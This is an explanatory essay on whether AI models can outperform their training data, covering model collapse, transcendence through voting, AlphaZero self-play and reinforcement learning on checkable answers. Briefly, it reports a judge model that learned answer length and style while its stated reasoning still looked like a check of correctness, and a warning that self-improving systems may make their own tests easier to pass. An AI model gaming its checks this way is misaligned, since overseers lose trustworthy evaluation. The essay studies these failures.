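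They built a simple version of this with rule 30. A program generated 32 random cells and ran the rule for four steps. It then hid the first few of the original cells, and the model had to predict the result from the rest. Hiding three cells leaves eight possible starting rows. To do well, the model must use the early part of the result to rule out some of these rows, then use the remaining ones to predict the rest of the result.

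The model learned to do this as well as is theoretically possible. The training it needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as one would expect if it were checking every possibility. The program that generated the data only ran the rule forwards and deleted part of the input, without ever inferring a hidden cell.

An easier version used random sequences of eight symbols, where a table gave the probability of each symbol following another. The model was given this table with the entries for some symbols removed. To predict a sequence well, it had to look up the remaining probabilities and estimate the missing ones from the sequence itself. It learned to look up probabilities first and to estimate them later. It absorbed the most structure when only part of the table was missing, because it then needed both methods.

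These experiments used small models and artificial data, so they don't show how much a large language model gains in this way from human writing. They do refute the general claim that a model trained by imitation can learn only the procedures that produced its data. Finzi and colleagues offer them as a reply to the belief that AI trained on human data cannot surpass human intelligence.

### What happens when a model imitates itself

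In all these experiments, a rule or a generating program outside the model determined the right answer, and the model's predictions could be wrong. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, consider what happens when a model's own output becomes the standard.

Let Q be the probabilities that a model gives to different outputs, and train a successor R on samples from Q. The successor's average loss is

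H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

H(Q) is the unpredictability of the old model's output, which the successor cannot change. D(Q‖R) measures how much the two models differ. It is never negative and is zero only when R is identical to Q. The best possible successor is therefore an exact copy. Any difference counts as an error, even one that would make the successor more intelligent.

In practice, the copy gets worse because it learns from a limited sample. Zenil and colleagues measure a model's diversity by the chance that two randomly drawn outputs are of different kinds. If each generation copies the frequencies in N samples from the previous generation, this chance falls on average by a fraction 1/N each time. With two equally common kinds of output and 100 samples per generation, the chance starts at 0.5, falls to about 0.18 after 100 generations and is close to zero after 500.

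Researchers call this decline *model collapse*. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes an early stage, in which a model loses rare cases, and a late stage, in which its output has little resemblance to the original data. For example, a fact that appears once in every thousand texts has about a 37 percent chance of being absent from a sample of a thousand. If it is absent, the next model, trained only on that sample, cannot recover it. Limits on what a network can represent and faults in the training procedure add further errors, which can build up over generations.

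Shumailov and colleagues tested this on OPT-125m, a small language model. They trained it on a collection of Wikipedia articles, had it generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. Performance declined, and later models began to generate text that the first model would never have produced. When each generation also trained on a random 10 percent of the original articles, the decline was minor.

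Much of the alarm that followed concerned a situation that developers can easily avoid. Many of the most dramatic results assumed that developers delete all their data after each round of training and then train only on the latest model's output. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, consider this unrealistic, though they still take the loss of rare cases seriously. They reviewed 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions, some of them in conflict. In one experiment with generated images, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. One research team called this a collapse, while another considered it evidence that collapse had been avoided.

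The share of real data in the training set can fall with each generation, as long as it falls slowly enough. Suppose each new generation is a mixture of the true distribution and the previous model. If the true distribution's share is a half, then a third, then a quarter and so on, the gap between model and truth shrinks towards zero. If the share falls faster, from a quarter to a ninth to a sixteenth and so on, half the original gap remains forever. Zenil and colleagues show that in this simple mixture, the gap shrinks to zero if and only if the sum of the shares grows without limit. When samples are limited, each generation must also have enough of them to keep random errors small compared with the correction from real data.

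A model can also train entirely on generated text without collapsing if the text comes from a stable source. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyzes networks of models that learn from one another and finds that collapse depends on whether errors from an unstable source can reach a model, and is "not an inevitable consequence of learning from synthetic data".

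Avoiding collapse is much easier than improving. Real data make a model's outputs more like those of the people who produced the data. Zenil and colleagues argue that to go further, a system needs a way to tell better outputs from merely different ones that doesn't depend on the model's own evaluations.

### Adding an independent test

Zenil and colleagues compared learning with and without such a test. They hid 48 simple programs that each generated a string of bits. A learner saw the first eight bits of a string and had to work out which of 11,250 candidate programs had generated it. It then added one bit to its evidence in each of 14 rounds.

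| Where the new bit came from | Accuracy on later bits | Correct program found |
|---|---|---|
| The learner's own prediction | 53.8% | 2.1% |
| The true value at a random position | 99.0% | 87.5% |
| The true value where the learner was least certain | 100% | 100% |

Guessing would be right about half the time, so the learner that relied on its own predictions did barely better than chance. Its theory still fitted the evidence it had accepted perfectly, as the others' theories did, because it had made up that evidence itself. The comparison is somewhat uneven, since the other two learners received 14 true bits and this one received none. It shows clearly that a learner's agreement with itself is no sign of progress, but it provides little evidence about tests that only mark an answer right or wrong.

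*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyzes a simple statistical model that retrains on its own output after a verifier removes some of it. In this model, filtering can turn decline into improvement, depending on how biased and how selective the verifier is. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which training on verified synthetic data worked much better than training on unverified data and, in some settings, better than training on the full set of human-written examples.

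Li and colleagues put the requirement into a formula. Let D be the data a model already has and S an outside signal, such as the result of running a piece of code. They call the training loop *open* if

I(X;S|D) > 0

which means that the signal carries information about the task beyond what is already in the data. For a model Z that goes through repeated rounds of training, the data-processing inequality then gives

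I(X; new Z) ≤ I(X; old Z) + I(X;S | old Z)

If there is no outside signal, the last term is zero and the model's information cannot grow. With a signal, it can grow by at most the value of that term, though training may not reach that maximum.

### How far the two sides agree

Zenil and colleagues, whose subtitle says self-improvement is "not near" without a further ingredient, disagree less than it may seem with Finzi and colleagues, who argue that computation can create new information. Zenil and colleagues do not claim that a machine needs a constant supply of human writing. They count a program that plays chess against itself as open because the rules determine who won, and a mathematical system with a proof checker as open for the same reason. They also describe Fable and Astra, two recent AI systems, as no longer purely statistical language models, which in their view makes them better,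 though still limited, candidates for building explicit models of how things work.

They also accept that computing can make fixed information usable. Imagine a prize in one of 1,024 closed boxes. The row of boxes determines the prize's location, which takes 10 bits to specify, but an observer who has opened none of them knows nothing about it. After opening 512 boxes, the observer has gained 5.5 bits on average. The boxes have not changed, and the data-processing inequality still holds.

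This point is needed to make sense of Li and colleagues' criterion. A proof checker is a program that applies fixed rules, so if the training data already state those rules, its verdicts follow from them and the submitted proofs. Strictly speaking, I(X;S|D) is then zero, and by that criterion the checker should be useless. It is useful because a model with limited compute can't work out everything that follows from its data, and the checker reliably does a calculation that the model might get wrong. The result of an experiment, however, may not follow from anything already known. A machine could therefore go far beyond its makers in mathematics without new data, but it would need new data to find the mass of a newly discovered particle.

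Both sides' reasoning implies that progress should be fastest where correct answers are easy to check. Li and colleagues list mathematics, programming and formal reasoning as such areas. They expect more trouble with creative work and difficult judgments about safety, where the best available check is often another AI model.

One of their own experiments shows what can go wrong. They trained a model to judge whether answers met a user's requirements, which it had to infer itself. Each new version learned from the previous version's verdicts. The answers stayed the same, but the judge accepted fewer and fewer of them until it rejected almost all, even though its individual criticisms still looked plausible.

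Another judge was supposed to recognize correct solutions to problems in mathematics, code and logic. By mistake, all the correct examples in its training data came from a model that wrote long answers, and all the incorrect ones from a model that wrote short answers, so the judge learned to recognize length and style. Its training score kept rising while its accuracy on a balanced test stalled, and its written reasoning still appeared to be about correctness. The problem disappeared when the researchers balanced the sources.

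A test doesn't have to be perfect to be useful for training. Li and colleagues had a judge score 1,000 answers 16 times each against lists of requirements. For only 24 percent of the answers did the judge give the same verdict on every requirement all 16 times. Training with this judge still worked well, including on new kinds of tasks. They explain that random errors tend to cancel out over many examples, while a consistent bias adds up.

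Self-improvement across all subjects would be harder than any of these cases. The rules of chess never change, but a system trying to get better at science must also invent new experiments and improve its own standards of success. Zenil and colleagues warn that such a system might gradually make its tests easier to pass. They regard this as a design problem, which neither theorem makes impossible to solve.

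## Can a model that imitates people outperform all of them?

A model trained only to imitate experts can outperform all of them if they make different mistakes, although the survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) notes that such models generally aren't designed to do so.

### Averaging and voting

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, give this effect a name and a definition. Suppose k experts f₁, …, f_k answer questions, and let R(f) be the average reward that f earns on a set of test questions. A model f̂ trained on the experts' answers achieves *transcendence* if

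R(f̂) > max R(fᵢ)

where the maximum is over the experts. The model only has to beat the best single expert on the test as a whole. It doesn't have to beat whichever expert is best at each question.

Their first result is negative. They assume that each expert is equally likely to have answered any given question, and that the model has unlimited data and fits it perfectly. The model's probabilities then equal the average of the experts' probabilities. If the model answers by drawing at random from them, its reward is

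R(f̂) = (R(f₁) + … + R(f_k)) / k

A model that gives each answer as often as the experts it imitates will perform at their average level, so it can't outperform the best of them. If it always gives its most likely answer instead, it can outperform the best expert, because this amounts to holding a vote among the experts.

For example, suppose three chess players face the same three positions. Each position has one good move, and each player gets a different position wrong.

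| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player A | Wrong | Right | Right | 2/3 |
| Player B | Right | Wrong | Right | 2/3 |
| Player C | Right | Right | Wrong | 2/3 |
| Model that draws at random | Right 2/3 of the time | Right 2/3 of the time | Right 2/3 of the time | 2/3 |
| Model that picks the most likely move | Right | Right | Right | 1 |

If we add a fourth position in which all three players make the same bad move, the model makes it too, however it chooses, because it has no other move to imitate there. Each player's score falls to 1/2 and the voting model's to 3/4. The voting model is still ahead, but only because of the first three positions.

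If only player C finds the good move in the fourth position and the other two agree on a bad one, they outvote C. Player C and the voting model then both score 3/4, and the model no longer beats the best expert.

The right answer wins if it gets more votes than any other answer, even without a majority. Zhang and colleagues prove that voting also works when each expert knows one subject and guesses at random in the others. Suppose a model imitates ten such players, and only one of them understands a position with 30 legal moves. The good move gets a probability of 13 percent and each of the others 3 percent, so the model picks the good move. Imitating a single expert is enough if that expert's mistakes are random, because no particular mistake then occurs as often as the right answer.

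### Learning chess from weak players

Language models have a setting called *temperature* (τ) that makes their choices more or less random. The software raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose a model gives three moves probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of the first move rises to 66 percent, and at 0.1 to more than 99 percent. With a temperature near zero, the model therefore almost always chooses the most probable move, as if the people it imitates had voted, instead of drawing one at random.

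Zhang and colleagues tested this with games from Lichess, a chess website. They trained networks of 50 million parameters only on games between players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The networks, called ChessFormers, learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game, without access to a board or the rules. Each then played 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish, and lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

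At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both reached around 1500. At a temperature of 1, they showed no such gain. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform those players at any temperature.

Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the 1000 model's estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions. The model also chose Stockfish's preferred move 30 percent of the time, up from 23 percent. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder, and that they blunder in different ways.

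Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 1500 model failed because the players it learned from made moves that were too similar. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes random errors, but a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player in the same way. In positions common enough to compare, moves did become less varied as the rating cap rose. Nearly every middle-game position occurs only once, so the researchers could not check most of them. The model also can't take a literal vote among players' moves in those positions and has to generalize from similar ones.

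*CHSM8* (2026) gives some evidence that the 1500 ChessFormer's data or training kept it from getting much beyond 1500, rather than its small size or the lack of a board. In 200-game matches, the paper's own chess model came out 363 Elo points ahead of the 1500 ChessFormer but only 166 ahead of Chess-GPT, which is about the same size as ChessFormer and also reads games as text. This suggests that such a network can play about 200 points better than ChessFormer did.

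Zhang and colleagues also found that lower temperatures improved several language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages. This shows that removing random errors helps with language too, but it doesn't show that the models surpassed the people who wrote their training data.

### Specialists and combined knowledge

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a model can surpass the people it imitates. In *skill denoising*, the model averages out individual people's mistakes, as a majority vote can. In *skill selection*, it learns each subject from the people who know it. In *skill generalization*, it combines different people's knowledge to answer a question that none of them could answer.

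They tested all three in a fictional world of about 25,000 people, places and things connected by 54,500 facts. The names were invented, so a model could not already know the facts. Simulated experts each believed some of the true facts and wrote paragraphs about the world. In the denoising and selection experiments, the experts also held false beliefs, such as the wrong country for a city. They trained a language model on these paragraphs, then tested it by having it complete sentences about the true facts.

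To test denoising, every expert wrote about everything and made independent errors. With 100 experts who each had only 20 percent of the facts right, the model answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly when it always chose the most likely answer. At a temperature of 1, where it picked answers at random according to their probabilities, it did about as well as a single expert.

Skill selection doesn't need a low temperature. Imagine a lawyer and a chemist who each answer every question in their own field correctly and every question in the other's field wrongly. On a test divided equally between law and chemistry, each scores 50 percent. If each wrote 90 percent of the training answers in their own field, a model that draws at random from those answers scores 90 percent. Zhang and colleagues' negative result doesn't apply, because it assumed that each expert was equally likely to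 have answered any question. Abreu and colleagues show that for a model to beat two experts a and b in this way, the average of

(r_a − r_b) × (g_a − g_b)

over the test questions must be positive. Here r is the reward each expert would earn on a question, and g is the probability that a training answer to it came from that expert. In other words, the better expert on a question must usually be the one who writes about it.

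In the simulation, the model became almost perfectly accurate when there were enough experts and they mostly kept to their subjects, even if each knew only 1 percent of the facts. Real writers do not always do this. In *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, Cunningham (2023) points out that the people who write the most about some subjects, such as conspiracy theories, may be the least accurate. A model that learned only from them would do worse than the average person.

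Generalization was much harder. Suppose one expert knows where a character died and another knows who governs that place. Neither can say who governs the place where the character died, but a model that has learned both facts might. The model learned the individual facts almost perfectly and was also trained on 80,000 two-step questions that a single expert could answer. It then correctly answered 34 percent of the questions that required two experts, compared with 20 percent for a method that guesses the most common answer of the right type. When the model wrote down the intermediate answer first, it scored over 60 percent. Abreu and colleagues note that this turns the task back into skill selection, since some expert knows the answer to each step.

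Their theory suggested that a learner that prefers simple rules would combine facts once the worked examples took more space to store than the facts themselves. There were 80,000 examples and 54,500 facts, so unless combining facts itself takes a lot of space, the theory overestimated how readily this model would combine them.

Larger models also struggle to combine facts without writing out the steps. In *ImplicitHop* (2026), three large models correctly answered only 37 to 64 percent of questions that required combining two facts they knew from memory, and at most 12 percent of those that required four. When the prompt supplied the facts, they correctly answered at least 94 percent of questions that required combining up to three.

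*Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) found that a standard network answered almost no two-step questions if the linking item had never appeared in a two-step training example. A modified design solved nearly all of them when it was trained only on the answers, but when it was trained to predict every word, as language models are, its accuracy rose and then fell. Imitation alone is therefore an unreliable way to learn to combine facts without writing out the steps, although models that write them out can avoid much of the problem.

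### When the majority is wrong

The Condorcet jury theorem of 1785 explains why a majority vote can be more accurate than a single voter. If voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. If each voter is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 65 percent of the time with three voters and about 98 percent of the time with 101.

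People who read the same books tend to make the same mistakes. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives a formula for how much this reduces the value of N votes:

effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between two voters' errors. If ρ is 0.3, eight votes are worth only 2.6 independent ones. By the same formula, even a million votes would be worth only about 3.3.

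Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested the effect of shared errors by training small language models on contradictory mathematics. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in some training sets and followed one false rule per problem type in others. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its data would assign the correct solution a probability of 50%.

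| Result for the 86-million-parameter model | Random errors | One false rule |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given to the correct solution, out of all the solutions considered | 59.0% | 48.8% |
| New problems solved by always choosing the likeliest next character | 52.8% | 35.5% |

The models partly filtered out random errors but did not favor the truth over a consistent false rule. The difference was larger when correct solutions were a minority. With four random errors for every correct solution, correct solutions made up 20 percent of the examples but received about 36 percent of the probability. With four examples of the false rule for every correct solution, the models assigned the false answer a higher probability in 90 percent of comparisons. These were small models trained on artificial data, so the exact percentages may not apply to large ones.

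Large models share many mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 percent of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but when models got a question wrong, on average 87 percent of them chose the same wrong option. Asking one model repeatedly doesn't solve this problem. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) points out that if a model's most likely answer is wrong, more samples only make that answer more likely to win the vote.

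A learner can sometimes do better by working out whom to trust. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, trained language models on labels from people of very unequal skill, such as judgments on whether a comment was toxic. Their method assumes that the probability of a person choosing a particular label is

β × (the model's probability for that label) + (1 − β)/K

where K is the number of possible labels and β is the person's reliability. The model learns β during training without ever seeing the correct labels. People whose labels fit no pattern end up with a low β and little influence. On three sets of real labels, the method beat the strongest alternative, including majority voting, by 2.9 percentage points on average. In simulations, some of which had one reliable person outnumbered by two poor ones, it beat ordinary training in 152 of 162 configurations.

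So a correct minority does not always lose, but the method requires a record of who gave each label. Text collected from the web often lacks that record.

### Answers that nobody gave

Voting and selection can only find answers that someone already gave. In the example with three positions, the voting model scored 1, but in each position two players had already found the move it chose. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that removing errors is not evidence that a model can devise solutions beyond those of a human expert. Abreu and colleagues leave the discovery of new skills out of their classification.

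Cunningham distinguishes beating the best person overall from a "super-strong" standard, which compares the machine on each question with whoever answers that question best. He argues that a model can beat the best person overall by reducing noise and learning from specialists, but can't meet the super-strong standard this way. To do that, it would have to combine knowledge in new ways, find patterns that people missed or use knowledge that people have but can't put into words.

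Cunningham uses a model trained on astronomical records to illustrate how a model might learn patterns that people missed. If asked where Venus will be on a certain date, the model might repeat an astronomer's mistaken theory. But if asked to complete a record of where someone observed Venus on that date, it might give the true position, because the records it learned from describe the actual sky. The planets' movements partly determined those records, so the model isn't only imitating people. Cunningham knew of no clear example of a language model outperforming people in this way. The experiments on epiplexity support the narrower point that a model can learn, by predicting data, to make inferences that nobody made in producing the data.

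A model may also draw on knowledge from previous training. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes earlier work in which a GPT-4-level model learned a task only from the answers of a much weaker, GPT-2-level model, yet recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between them. Explanations include the stronger model's greater capacity and ending its training before it had copied all the weaker model's mistakes. But the stronger model had already learned a great deal from other text, so this result doesn't show that it outperformed everyone it had learned from.

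Knowledge that people can't put into words may be easier to use. Many people can recognize a good summary more easily than they can write one. Cunningham cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model on people's ratings of summaries. Raters preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 70 percent of the time, though he cautions that the human writers may not have been trying to meet the raters' criteria. This kind of training goes beyond imitation because the model learns from judgments of its own attempts.

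## Can learning by trial and feedback go beyond human examples?

A system that learns from the results of its own attempts can go beyond its teachers, because judging an attempt doesn't require knowing how to succeed. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 is a solution. A chess referee doesn't have to be able to beat either player. A proof checker can confirm that every line of a proof follows from earlier lines, though it couldn't have found the proof itself.

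If a program prefers a better move than the one a grandmaster played, training it to imitate the grandmaster makes the better move less likely. Training it by reward makes that move more likely, provided that the move wins more games. But reward can only strengthen the move once the program has happened to try it. Much of the dispute over language models is about whether they ever produce answers better than the human examples they learned from.

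### Go and chess without human games

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to surround territory. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), programs had to learn the game because it is so subtle that no scientist found good rules of thumb for them to use. DeepMind's first AlphaGo programs learned partly by imitating 100,000 games by top amateurs and partly by playing against themselves, according to Quanta Magazine (2017). In 2016 AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol.

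Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. It started with the rules and random moves, and after three days of training it beat the original AlphaGo 100 games to 0, as Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) reports. The program played about five million games against itself in training, according to a summary of *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, the paper that introduced it. During that training, it found advanced strategies that human players had missed for thousands of years.

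A more general version, AlphaZero, also learned chess and the Japanese game shogi. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it works. A neural network takes a position and produces a probability p for each move and an estimate v of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Before choosing a move, the program explores many possible continuations, favouring moves it has rarely tried or that the network rates highly. Each move's share of this exploration becomes its new probability, π. These new probabilities are usually better than the network's first guess because the program has looked ahead.

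The program chooses moves for both sides in this way until the game ends, and the rules then give the result z, which is −1, 0 or +1. Training adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small penalty for large parameters. The first term falls as the network gets better at predicting who will win. The second falls as its first guess at a move gets closer to what it would choose after looking ahead. If the network gave a move 10 percent and the search raised that to 60, training pushes the network's own figure towards 60. The improved network then guides a better search. AlphaZero therefore does imitate a player, but the player is a slightly stronger version of itself.

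Self-play also provides an opponent of the right strength. A beginner who only played Kasparov would lose every game and could not tell from the results which moves were better.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training. In a match of 100 games, the fully trained version won 28, drew 72 and lost none, although it examined only 80,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 70 million. It also beat a champion shogi program by 90 games to 8, with two draws. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish so quickly only because 5,000 specialized chips were generating games at once. A single chip would have needed more than two years.

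AlphaZero started with the rules of chess, a way to represent the board, a network design and a search method, but no human games, opening theory or piece values. During training it discovered the 12 openings that human players use most often. Much of what people had learned about chess was evidently correct, and the program rediscovered it before going further.

### Marking a language model's answers

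Developers train language models in a similar way on problems with checkable answers. They start with a *base model*, which has learned only by imitating text. The model attempts each problem several times, a program marks the attempts right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more likely.

One widely used method gives each attempt the weight

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s

where rᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, r̄ is the average for the group of attempts, and s is the standard deviation. If two of eight attempts are right, each right one gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. This will happen 92 percent of the time with a problem that the model solves on one attempt in a hundred.

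AlphaGo Zero could begin with random moves because even random players eventually finish a game, and one of them wins. A language model that began with random words would almost never write a correct solution, so it needs human text to get started. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, suspect that starting this way also limits what the model can learn. Most of its attempts resemble what it would have written anyway, and those that differ greatly are usually nonsense and earn no reward.

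### What happens with many attempts

To test whether training adds new abilities, researchers often give the trained model and its base model many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem in 2 percent of attempts has about a 0.6 percent chance (0.98²⁵⁶) of failing 256 times in a row, so it has about a 99.4 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The score for a whole test is the average of this probability of success over its problems.

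Training can raise the score for one attempt and lower the score for many. Suppose a test has only two problems.

| | Chance of solving A | Chance of solving B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 2% | 11% | 99.7% |
| Trained model | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is four times as likely to be right first time, but it can no longer solve B at all.

Yue and colleagues found much the same pattern in real models. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with their trained versions in mathematics, and ran similar comparisons in programming and on problems with pictures. The trained models did better with few attempts, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and usually overtook them. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 821 olympiad-style problems it had not trained on.

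| | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 training steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 450 training steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Of the 30 problems in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, the base model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the base model had not solved. The base model also assigned high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, so it could plausibly have written them itself. Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already produce, but doesn't teach it new ways to reason.

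Lucky guesses might explain part of the result. Every answer in the AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999, so someone who guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64 percent chance of hitting the right answer to a given problem at least once. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved. In the AIME, they found sound reasoning for five of the six problems they could judge. The programming results are also hard to explain by luck, because a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

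The conclusion about new reasoning is harder to establish, because it depends on how many attempts the base model is allowed. A base model gives some probability to every possible text, including any proof. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would produce a correct solution after an astronomical number of attempts. They reasonably chose limits that were practical, but a skill that would take the base model a billion attempts to show is new for any practical purpose.

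They did find one method, *distillation*, that widened the range of problems a model could solve. It trains a model on worked solutions written by a stronger one. A small model trained this way on DeepSeek-R1's solutions did better than its base model, however many attempts the two were given. DeepSeek-R1 had itself learned partly by reinforcement learning, starting from a much larger base model, so the result doesn't show where DeepSeek-R1's methods came from.

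### When better steps add up to a new skill

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives*, argue that making old skills more reliable can create new ones. If a problem takes five steps and a model gets each one right 30 percent of the time, it solves the whole problem 0.24 percent of the time (0.3⁵). If training raises the success rate for each step to 70 percent, the model solves the problem 17 percent of the time.

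They tested this with four invented kinds of algebra, so that the models could not have seen the problems before. In one of them, each element is a string of three letters, and combining two strings means adding the letters' positions in the alphabet, starting from A = 0 and going back to A after Z. For example, ACZ combined with BBC gives BDB. They trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, on 12,800 single-step problems and tested them on 800 problems that took two to five steps.

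Before training, the models failed some of the test problems on all 128 attempts. After training, they solved 22.6 percent of these problems at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of 60 percent. Multiplying the success rates for the separate steps gave a good prediction of success on the whole problem.

A model that fails a problem 128 times could still have a true success rate of up to about 2.3 percent, and at that rate it would almost certainly solve the problem within 256 attempts. The failures therefore don't prove that the model can't solve it, and Wang and colleagues agree that training may have added no new knowledge. But a rise in the success rate from nearly zero to 60 percent is a new ability in the ordinary sense of the word. We would say that a pianist who used to stumble in every bar of a sonata and can now get through it has learned to play it.

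Training also damaged some skills. It maximizes the average reward, so a model can get worse at something it did well if it improves more elsewhere. The Llama and Gemma models got noticeably worse at some single-step problems they had mastered, while the Qwen models lost little.

### Moving the boundary with a little help

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to train models to solve problems that the base model fails every time. A model learns nothing from these problems in ordinary training, because every attempt gets a weight of zero. The researchers gave five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters up to 256 attempts at each training problem to find problems at the edge of their ability. A teacher model wrote solutions to between 20 and 43 of these, and each model trained on the solutions before going through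 reinforcement learning. They repeated the cycle three times.

On two years of AIME problems and a set of 500 easier ones, the average score for 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points. It fell by half a point with ordinary reinforcement learning. The new versions solved 226 of the 538 cases in which a base model had failed every attempt, but failed 38 that the base models had solved.

This is evidence that the boundary can move, but not that reinforcement learning alone can move it, because the teacher's solutions brought in outside knowledge. Cai and colleagues did not compare their method with learning from those solutions alone, so we can't tell how much each part contributed. They do cite earlier work in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning widened the range of problems a model could solve.

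### Losing rare solutions

The groups of failed attempts may also explain why ordinary training leaves a model unable to solve some problems it could solve before. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, looked at problems that Qwen2.5-7B solved on fewer than 10 percent of attempts, but often enough that 256 attempts had a fair chance of including a success. For the problems it solved least often, most groups of eight attempts contain no success to reinforce. Training on other problems keeps changing the same parameters and makes the model's answers less varied, so the model may stop producing the rare correct solution before training ever rewards it.

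In Zhou's experiments, the score for 256 attempts on these problems fell by 39 percentage points, even though the score on the full olympiad-style test hardly changed. To reduce this loss, Zhou's method kept the trained model close to the base model's behaviour on any problem where the base model had failed eight trial attempts. On the full test, this raised the score for 256 attempts from 68.3 percent with ordinary training to 73.0, and the score for one attempt from 25.1 to 29.0. The method preserves rare solutions but, as Zhou says, does not discover new ones.

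These figures call for some caution. The scores for the base model and for one of the three training runs match those of Yue and colleagues to the decimal, so the study is not an independent replication. It also reports about 650 lost problems in the rarely solved group but only about 200 overall, which is impossible unless the two totals are defined differently.

### A few decisions

Reinforcement learning may change very little of what a model writes. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 120 AIME problems. Reinforcement learning had raised its score for one attempt from 10.0 to 19.3 percent. They let the base version write the solutions, but used the trained version's choice wherever the two versions differed on the most likely next word. This affected about 4 percent of the words and raised the base version's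 score to 18.4 percent, recovering 90.5 percent of the gain from training.

The trained model began its solutions with "Alright". Just forcing the base model to start with that word recovered 35 percent of the gain. The trained model also wrote "Wait" nearly six times per solution, while the base model hardly used it. But making the base model write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places cut its score to 4.5 percent. The benefit seems to come from stopping to check at the right moment, along with many less noticeable word choices.

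Each borrowed word also changed what the base model wrote next, so a small number of borrowed words had a large effect. The base model's solutions became almost twice as long.

With 256 attempts, the base and trained models each solved about 61 percent of the problems, as Yue and colleagues would expect. The combination solved 67.5 percent. So the choices the trained model had learned were more useful than its own score suggested, perhaps because it had also lost variety. Zhang, Lu and colleagues point out that this does not prove training created solutions the base model could never have found.

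In the study by Cai and colleagues, Qwen3-8B solved only 23 percent of the problems from one year of the AIME and 12 percent from another in 256 attempts. Zhang, Lu and colleagues found that the base version of that model solved 68 percent over four years of the contest. Part of the improvement that Cai and colleagues found in Qwen3-8B may therefore be recovery from an unusually poor start.

### Models that set their own problems

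A language model can also invent the problems it trains on. Commonly, the model alternates between proposing small programming tasks and solving them. Suppose a program doubles a number and adds one. The model might get the program and the input 3, and have to find the output, 7. It might instead get the program and the output and have to find the input, or get several inputs and outputs and have to write the program. A computer can check each answer by running the code.

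Such systems often improve quickly and then stall. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, found that the epiplexity, or learnable structure, of the invented tasks went up and down sharply over repeated rounds instead of growing. The solver got worse, and the proposer's tasks fell into a few patterns. In an earlier system they describe, the proposer drifted towards trivial programs that return their input.

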